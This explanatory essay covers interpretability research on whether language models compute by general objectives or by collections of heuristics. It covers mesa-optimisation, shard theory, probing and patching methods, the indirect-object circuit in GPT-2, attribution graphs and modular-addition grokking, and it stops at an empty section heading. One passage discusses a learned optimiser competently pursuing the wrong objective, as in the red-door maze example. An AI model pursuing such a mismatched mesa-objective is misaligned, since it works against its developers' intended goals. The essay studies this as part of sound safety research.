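# General objectives or narrow heuristics: what interpretability shows about how language models compute

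## What would count as a general objective, and what as a heuristic?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Its developers set up a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts text well, and further training rewards the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Nobody designs the computation that the trained model uses to choose words, and it can't simply be read off the weights.

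Researchers have two broad pictures of what that computation might be. In one, the model has something like a goal, an internal standard of success that it uses to choose among possible outputs, whatever the task. In the other, the model is a huge collection of narrow rules, each of which responds to some pattern in the text and survived training because it helped. Interpretability is the study of the inner workings of neural networks, and researchers in the field try to find out which picture fits, and where. To do that, they need to know something about what the networks consist of and define both pictures precisely enough to test them.

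### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. A transformer receives text as short chunks called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. The transformer uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To write a reply, the surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token reply takes about 500 forward passes.

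The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, an early layer's result stays available to much later layers unless something cancels it.

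Each layer contains attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position scores the earlier positions for relevance and copies in a mixture of their information, weighted by the scores. In a text that begins "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She", a head at "She" might copy in information from "Curie". MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. For example, an MLP might add the information "physicist" to a vector that encodes "Marie Curie". After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

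The fixed number of layers matters for the question of goals because it limits how many steps a forward pass can take in sequence. No layer can repeat until it produces a satisfactory answer. A model can loop only across passes, by reading the text it has already written. Current models rely heavily on this and often write long stretches of reasoning before they answer. A model could therefore search for a good answer in its written reasoning, by listing candidates and rejecting them, even if every forward pass ran on simple rules.

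### Search and rules

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the search picture its standard form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces also searches, the training procedure is called the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". The standard by which the network selects is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two can differ.

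This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any search; its designer did the searching. Evan Hubinger said on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI alignment research, that optimisation is notoriously hard to define and that the paper's mechanistic definition was a deliberate choice. The main alternative he mentioned was the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

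A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and makes certain outputs more likely. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how following heuristics differs from pursuing goals. Plants follow heuristics that natural selection fixed in advance, while human brains also work out how to achieve goals, which is how humans came to build computers.

### Two ways to find a charger

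A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with its charger in the top right corner. One program consists of rules that move the robot right until it reaches the rightmost column, then up until it reaches the corner, where it stops. Another program searches for a route. It stores a map of the grid and the charger's location, lists the possible routes, counts the steps in each and takes the shortest. If several routes tie, it picks the one that makes all its rightward moves first. The two programs behave identically from every starting square. From the second column and third row, for example, both move the robot three squares right and then two up.

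If someone moves the charger to the top left corner, the rule program still drives to the top right and stops on bare floor. The search program drives to the charger, but only if a camera or a person has updated the stored square. Without that update, it also drives to the empty corner, and an onlooker couldn't tell the two programs apart. But changing the stored square is enough to send the search program anywhere else, while the rule program has no such square, so someone would have to write new rules to redirect it.

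A better set of rules can behave more like the search program. Suppose the robot reads the charger's position from a camera, then closes the horizontal distance followed by the vertical distance. This program doesn't evaluate any routes, but it still reaches a charger anywhere on an open floor. If a wall is in the way, the robot pushes against it, while the search program, with the wall on its map, steers the robot around it.

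These three programs help to separate four properties that discussions of "goals" in AI often run together.

A system *represents* an objective if part of its internal state encodes the standard of success. This is a weak finding on its own, because a language model trained on chess books may well encode what makes a move good without using that information to pick its own moves.

A system may *compare options* by how well they meet the objective. Both programs represent where the charger is, but only the search program compares options this way.

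Machinery may be general in the sense that it *serves many tasks*. A conventional chess program compares millions of positions by a represented standard, but it isn't general in this sense because it can only play chess.

Finally, a system may be *retargetable*, meaning that changing only the represented objective redirects the whole system towards a new end. A household thermostat is retargetable to a small extent, since turning the dial redirects it, though it never compares options. The camera program is also retargetable, because a false reading of the charger's position will send the robot to that position. The search program accepts a wider range of ends than the camera program, which can only approach a point. For example, given a score for each square, such as its distance from the stairs, the search program can look for the highest score.

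A general objective is a standard of success, represented inside the system, that guides its choices across many different tasks. A mesa-optimiser need not have one, since a network that had learned to search for good moves in a single board game would count as a mesa-optimiser. Retargetability is the property that experimenters can test most directly, by altering the supposed objective inside the network and checking whether behaviour changes to match across tasks. But a system can pass that test without searching, as the thermostat does.

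### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

It is tempting to settle the matter from outside by asking whether the system acts as though it were maximising something. The trouble is that everything does. Write π(h) for the action that a system takes after a history h of inputs and actions, and define a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes or actions, as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

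Under this function, the system scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can score higher. The rule program maximises the function on the bare floor where the charger used to be. So does a bottle cap, whose "behavioural objective", as Hubinger and colleagues put it, is to behave like a bottle cap. Katja Grace (2021), restating the argument, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground.

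*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the researcher Rohin Shah's argument about AI. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviours are not goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that Shah misses an important connection between goal-directed behaviour and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are consistency conditions under which an agent's choices among gambles maximise expected utility.

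The function U is constructed after seeing the behaviour, so it predicts nothing about behaviour on the next floor plan. An objective fixed in advance, such as "end up at the charger in as few steps as possible", does make predictions, and repeated correct predictions on unfamiliar floors are some evidence for it. But several mechanisms could still produce the same behaviour. On open floors the camera program passes every test that the search program passes, and a large enough table of rules can reproduce any finite set of results. Choosing among these mechanisms requires looking inside the system and intervening there, with tools such as probes and activation patching.

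### What each picture predicts about new situations

The distinction matters in practice when a system encounters a situation its training did not cover. A system that searches can work out a good action at that point. A system made of heuristics has to rely on those it already has, so it should do well where familiar patterns recur and fail unevenly elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues turned this contrast into a small model of when training would produce search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Let training have P bits to spend over N kinds of situation, each of which needs an entirely different policy. Building a network that can itself apply x bits of search costs f(x) of the budget. The remainder goes into tuned rules, and the N situations have to share it. The network's own search applies in full wherever the network finds itself. Training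 then favours the x that maximises

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

In this model, more diverse situations favour search. Suppose, for example, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 49.5 bits from tuned rules and one bit from search in each situation. With 200 kinds, the best choice is x = 10, which uses all of P and gives 10 bits in each situation, compared with 5 from rules alone. The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that situations share nothing fits language least well, since a rule of grammar or arithmetic helps in many contexts.

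Their other argument is that the list of turns through one long maze takes more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so a training procedure biased towards short descriptions might find the general method even if it only saw the one maze. Critics doubt that gradient descent has the right sort of bias, and think training may just as easily produce one of the many sets of heuristics that perform about equally well. Hubinger and colleagues also argued that a limit on computing time favours rules worked out beforehand. For many models of 2019, which took far more computation to train than to run, they expected "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They thought that an ability to store and recall intermediate results would favour search. Today's models can do this in their written reasoning, so by that argument the balance has shifted towards search since 2019, at least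 for search that runs over many forward passes.

If search does arise, a model can competently pursue the wrong objective. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. An agent following a crude rule such as "approach red" could behave the same way in an easy maze. An unfamiliar and difficult route should distinguish the two, because an agent that searches will still find its way to the red objects.

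### Positions in between

Many researchers expect real networks to fit neither description exactly. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search through possible continuations and relies on heuristics, but years of such searching shaped those heuristics. They argue that networks similarly use rules that approximate parts of a search.

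Their reasons come largely from the architecture. Textbook search repeats one operation many times. A transformer with n layers would have to store a copy of that operation in each layer, and would get only about n steps. Compressed heuristics would probably make better use of the same space. They grant that transformers have some of what a shallow search needs. Attention narrows a large set of options, MLPs compute on what remains, and the residual stream keeps track of the state, so one layer could simulate an action and a later layer could evaluate it. They also point to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which plays better than the best humans even without its tree search, with an Elo rating of 3055. They concede that this does not show that the network optimises internally. It may simulate moves, or its heuristics may simply be very good.

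If this position is right, a network trained on the knapsack problem (fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items) should not learn either of the standard exact algorithms. A general language model should also use different circuits (sets of connected components) for chess and Go, even though one search method could serve both. Others disagreed with Hobbhahn and Peigné on each point. One objection was that a network with enough layers would learn the exact knapsack algorithm, and the answer was that such a finding would change the view "quite a bit". Another was that layers compute so many things at once that a network might have room for copies of a general search routine. Others cited evidence that transformers run something close to gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt, which would be a kind of optimiser.

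On this view, mesa-optimisation comes in degrees, and larger models do more of it. That seems right about the mechanism, but it makes the original question harder to answer, because "parts of a search" can mean almost anything. The four properties are more useful than the word "optimiser" because we can ask whether a messy stack of heuristics compares options, and whether changing one representation redirects it.

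The pseudonymous writer Sodium (2024) makes a stronger claim for rules in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. Sodium defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a logical operation. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Sodium hypothesizes that combined heuristics are a good description of everything a network computes, and, less confidently, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. On this account, networks handle new situations by combining old heuristics in new ways, and any searching or planning they do is also carried out by heuristics.

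That concession is also the hypothesis's weak point. Any computation can be broken down into enough simple functions, including the robot's search program, and Sodium admits that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. The hypothesis is meant to be testable because it predicts that people will be able to understand the decomposition, with an estimated thousand to million heuristics in a single forward pass. Critics replied that simple parts don't guarantee an understandable whole, since a computer is hard to understand even though it is made of simple logic gates. Sodium also acknowledges that the evidence is biased, because researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures.

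Other critics call the hypothesis false as it stands, citing the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Language models that reason in writing decode shifts of thirteen places unusually well, which looks like a memorised rule because that shift is by far the most common one online. But they also decode a shift of one place much better than its rarity would suggest, as if they were following a procedure that gets harder with each extra step. The dispute is partly about definitions. A model with a rule for each letter's neighbour and a limited ability to chain those rules would give the same results. Whether that counts as a bag of heuristics or an algorithm depends on how uniformly the model chains the rules.

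Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory as an account of how people form values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this builds an influence on decisions, a "shard", that becomes active in similar circumstances. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells the example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, then to model where it might be. Developers often train AI by reinforcement too, so the same might hold there. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Shard Theory* defines shards in both brains and artificial networks as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations".

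A shard can be far more sophisticated than a reflex. The juice shard can draw on a model of the world and steer a plan, and the entry suggests that some shards may be capable enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with one another. Under the theory, however, no single standard applies everywhere. Altering one shard should therefore redirect a system only in the circumstances that activate that shard, whereas altering a general objective should redirect the system in every task the objective guides.

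## How are mechanisms inside a language model found and tested?

Researchers must find a representation before they can test whether changing it redirects the whole model. If they run the model on their own computers, they can record its activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass, but even a small model produces a huge number of them, all unlabelled. Researchers use four basic methods to interpret them. Probes show that information is present, ablation shows that the model needs a part, patching shows that a part carries particular information, and steering shows that a direction in the activations can change behaviour.

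### Reading, removing, replacing and adding

A good language model continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose a researcher wants to know how the model does this.

A probe is a small predictor that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. To train one, the researcher runs the model on thousands of similar sentences, records the residual stream at one layer and position, and labels each recording with the name of the person who received the drink. Gradient descent then fits the probe, usually a simple linear function, to these labels. If the probe also works on new sentences, the information is available to later layers, but they may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far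 in advance, although the task requires no planning.

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component for a task by removing the component's contribution and checking whether performance falls. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero. But later layers may depend on its usual output, so a zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Many researchers instead substitute the component's average output over similar sentences. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as that a name comes next, and removes what varies, such as which name. Removing any large piece of a network does some damage, so careful researchers also ablate randomly chosen components for comparison.

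Activation patching uses two prompts with different answers, such as the sentence above and a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the output of one attention head. During a run on the second prompt, the researcher replaces that head's output with the saved one and lets the later layers run as usual. If the prediction shifts from "John" towards "Mary", the head's output carries information about which name should come next. Patching is a more precise test than ablation because the researcher can predict which answer should appear.

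A patched head might affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these routes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes it as four forward passes. The first two save the activations on both prompts. On the third, the researcher replaces the output of a sending head, holds the other heads at their saved values and lets only a chosen receiving head recompute. The fourth inserts the receiving head's new output and lets everything after it run normally. Any change in the prediction must then come from the sending head's effect on the receiving head.

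Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. A common method is to average the activations over polite text, subtract the average over rude text and add the difference at a middle layer. If the model's replies become more polite, the vector can influence politeness. But the model may not normally use it this way, since adding a large vector can have effects that ordinary activations don't.

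### A circuit for choosing a name

In 2022, Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research combined several of these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object.

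Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other name. The correct name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

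The team then worked backwards from the output, patching in activations from sentences with three different names, none of them repeated. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits at the last token, "to". Patching three heads in the later layers sharply reduced the logit difference. These name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To confirm that they copy names in general, the team passed many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. The team speculated that this hedging makes the model's mistakes less severe.

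To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", the team patched the paths into their queries. A query is a vector that encodes what an attention head looks for. The head compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position, and the closer the match, the more attention that position gets. Patching the paths from four heads in the middle layers made the name movers attend more to "John". These four heads, which the team called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from that name. The signal encodes both the name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more.

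The heads one step earlier detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one. Induction heads, which normally help a model continue repeated sequences, also detect the repetition, using previous token heads that record at each position which token came before. When the team changed only the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect. These heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John" and very little information about the name itself.

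Together, the heads find the names, rule out any that appear twice and output the one that remains. This is a heuristic, because it depends on repetition and not on who gave what to whom, so it should fail when both names appear twice. The team tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the trip to the store and before John's gift, so that Mary's name also appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

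### How much does the circuit explain?

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Because each head matters only at certain positions, the circuit includes just 1.1% of all head-position combinations. When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference fell only to 3.10, or 87% of the original. The team left the MLPs in place for this test. Removing every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains only the attention heads' part of the computation.

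Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. The team added eight of these heads, called backup name movers, to the circuit. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

The team also tested whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model had the same effect on both. It did for random selections and for whole classes of heads. But a search for selections that would expose a mismatch found some where the two differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. The circuit therefore describes the model's normal operation fairly well, but it omits much of what the model can use when heads are removed.

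### Sparse features, transcoders and attribution graphs

A single head or MLP may perform many functions. An MLP contains thousands of smaller units called neurons, but these are often hard to interpret too, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

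Researchers try to separate the concepts by training a second, more readable network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced one such design, the transcoder, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it passes through a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at once. If h is the vector that enters the MLP, the transcoder computes

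z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h' = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature activations and h' is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned in training, and f is a simple function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training penalises errors in h' and the number or strength of active features. If only features 12 and 407 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, then h' is twice column 12 of W_dec plus half of column 407, plus b_dec. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens that its column of W_dec makes more likely.

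In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended the design. In their cross-layer transcoders, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with these features gives a "replacement model". The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, the team adds the remaining errors back in and holds the attention patterns fixed, so that the outputs match the original's exactly.

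With attention fixed, if source feature s has activation a_s and connects to target feature t with weight w, then s directly contributes a_s × w to t. The sum of all contributions to t, including those from the input tokens and the errors, determines whether t becomes active. In an attribution graph, features are points and these contributions are arrows that lead from the prompt to the output. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the software keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the points and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

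A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may reach the same output by a different route. Researchers test the hypothesis by changing features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model therefore represented the state as an intermediate step and used it to produce the answer, although it also had a shortcut that linked Dallas to Austin.

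The team estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. In 2025 Anthropic released tools for making such graphs on models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers at several other organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

Researchers need to intervene on a feature even when its meaning looks obvious. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it, because that feature concerned the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When asked for the code for green, the model normally gave 00FF00, but with the second feature suppressed it gave 0000FF,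 the code for blue.

### Does a circuit serve only one task?

A model with a separate circuit for every task would look like a very large collection of narrow rules. Merullo and colleagues used the IOI circuit to test whether different tasks have separate circuits. They first found the same circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, and then gave that model a task that looks quite different, in which a prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks what colour the pencil is.

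The model uses much of the same machinery for both tasks. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In the middle of the circuit, the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads where the IOI task uses inhibition heads. Content gatherer heads direct the mover heads towards the right answer, while inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong one. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. Not all circuits overlap this much. In GPT-2 small, the known circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit.

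An intervention gave stronger evidence than the overlap. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't distinguish the wrong colours from the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads, along with a negative name mover, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. This shows that the mover heads respond to the same signal in a task where the model doesn't normally produce it properly. The edit isn't a way to improve the model, because making it requires knowing the right answer.

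Overlap between two tasks' circuits can mislead on its own, because the shared parts may be ones that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined six tasks, including addition, logic, IOI and science questions, in five models with two to four billion weights. It identified a circuit for each task, made up of the heads and MLPs that mattered for that task. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A second method of finding circuits gave a difference of 5.4 points. In one model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLPs, and one of the three heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

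Circuits made of individual neurons gave the opposite result. Performance on a task fell 27 to 29 points more when researchers removed that task's own circuit than when they removed another task's. But these circuits varied between examples of the same task. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example recurred in at least half of the task's examples, compared with roughly 80 to 90% of heads and MLPs. Whether a model seems to have general machinery or separate machinery for each task therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts researchers examine.

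Larger models seem to have parts that serve groups of related tasks, rather than a single task or all tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 tasks, grouped into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, it identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. The overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons averaged 12.9% within a group and 3.0% across groups. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons with those from an altered problem reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the group, but by only 2.5% on tasks outside it.

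This result doesn't rule out a single objective behind all the tasks, because the method could easily miss one. The method scores a neuron by how much its activation differs between two versions of a problem, multiplied by an estimate of its effect on the answer, so a neuron that is equally active on both versions scores zero. If a model applied a standing objective to every problem, the neurons representing it might well be equally active on both.

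Some parts also do the same job in very different contexts. De Varda and colleagues, in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), measured how much models use their circuit for sums written in digits when the sums are written in words. When they barely used it, their answers were almost always wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year of a journal's volume 36, which was 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

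### General parts and general objectives

A part of a model can be useful for many tasks without having anything to do with goals. A bank's software and a weather forecasting program can use the same addition routine, which contains neither the bank's aims nor the forecaster's. Evidence that a model reuses its parts counts against the idea that it has a separate rule for each task, but doesn't show that it pursues a general objective.

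*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of attention heads, called filter heads, in Meta's Llama-70B. When a prompt gives a list and then asks for the fruit in it, the queries of these heads encode something like "is this a fruit?", and the heads attend to the matching item. The team saved these queries and patched them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. In 86% of cases, the model picked the fruit from the new list. The same heads worked almost as well for people's professions (84%), but they worked only half the time for nationalities and 4% of the time for rhymes. They also had little effect when the question came before the list, because the model then relied more on marking matching items as it processed them.

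These heads have some of the properties of a system with an objective. They represent a criterion, compare the items on a list against it, and can use a different criterion when the original is replaced. But the criterion comes from the user's question and applies to only one step of one answer. The same query could be used to name the fruit on a list or to leave it out, so the query doesn't determine which the model should do.

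Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, redirected more of the computation at once. Each of their prompts stated three facts about which points in a diagram were connected, then asked whether the connection in one of them, either fact 1 or fact 2, was present. They averaged a model's activations under the instruction to read fact 2 and subtracted the average under the instruction to read fact 1. Leaving the written instruction unchanged, they added this difference at an early layer when the instruction said fact 1 and subtracted it when the instruction said fact 2. In both models tested, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for opposite answers, while random edits never changed it. Two later attention heads they tracked came to respond mostly to the other fact.

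That is a clear example of retargeting, but only between two instructions a user could have typed. The vector encodes which fact to read, and a model can follow such instructions whether or not it has any objective of its own. Evidence for a general objective would have to show that something in the model persists when the instructions change and affects how the model responds to them. Each of the four properties needs a different experiment.

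| Property | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Represents an objective | Train a probe to read how well an outcome meets the supposed standard, then test it on unfamiliar tasks | The probe still works when the wording and subject change |
| Compares options | Find where the model represents each option's score, then patch one score while leaving the options alone | The model switches to whichever option now scores highest |
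| Serves many tasks | Ablate the supposed machinery and, separately, random parts of the same size and kind | Unrelated tasks suffer much more than they do from the random ablation |
| Is retargetable | Replace only the represented objective, by patching or steering | The model competently pursues the new end, including on tasks that played no part in designing the edit |

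## Do language models do arithmetic by an algorithm or by many partial rules?

Arithmetic is a good test of whether training produces general procedures or only collections of rules, because the general method is familiar. Schoolchildren learn to add column by column, carrying where necessary, and the same steps work for numbers of any length. A network could instead memorise the sums it saw in training, or combine partial rules such as "the sum of two odd numbers is even". However, arithmetic can't show whether a model has an objective.

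### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of a learned algorithm comes from a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right. The team worked out from its weights how it did so.

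The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. With a smaller modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2, because moving 5 steps around a circle of seven positions and then 4 more completes one full turn and ends at 2.

A network can store a position on a circle as two numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle. For a modulus p, this one represents a and b by the angles wa and wb, where

w = 2πk / p

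and k is a whole number that sets the size of each step. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two positions using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, as 7 and 113 are, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

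| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single value of k is enough in principle, but the margin can be tiny. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The wrong answers that come close vary with k, so adding the scores for several values separates the right answer from the rest. The trained network used five values of k.

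The sum of those five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70%.

Like the search program in the charger example, this method scores every option and picks the best one. But the scoring standard is fixed in the output weights. The network has no stored target that someone could change from "the sum" to, say, "the product".

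### The switch from memorising to a general method

The network took time to learn the circle method. It soon answered every pair in its training data correctly but failed on other pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could follow the circle method as it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, its accuracy hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies harmed its answers on the training pairs more and more, so it was coming to rely on the circle method even for sums it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as the memorised answers faded.

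The main cause of the switch seems to be weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights. Memorising about 3,800 separate answers takes larger weights than the circle method does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this explanation, arguing that weight decay favours a generalising circuit over a memorising one because the generalising circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, Nanda and colleagues' networks never switched from memorising to the general method. This is a small example of the bias that Hubinger and colleagues thought might lead training to general methods.

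Even on this task, networks don't all learn the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes an alternative, the Pizza. In the Pizza, a network averages the two positions on the circle and finds which slice contains the midpoint. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention can switch it between the two algorithms. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

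*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is favoured by every group. So even a network with a compact algorithm may consist of parts that each only narrow down the answer.

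### A bag of heuristics in full-size models

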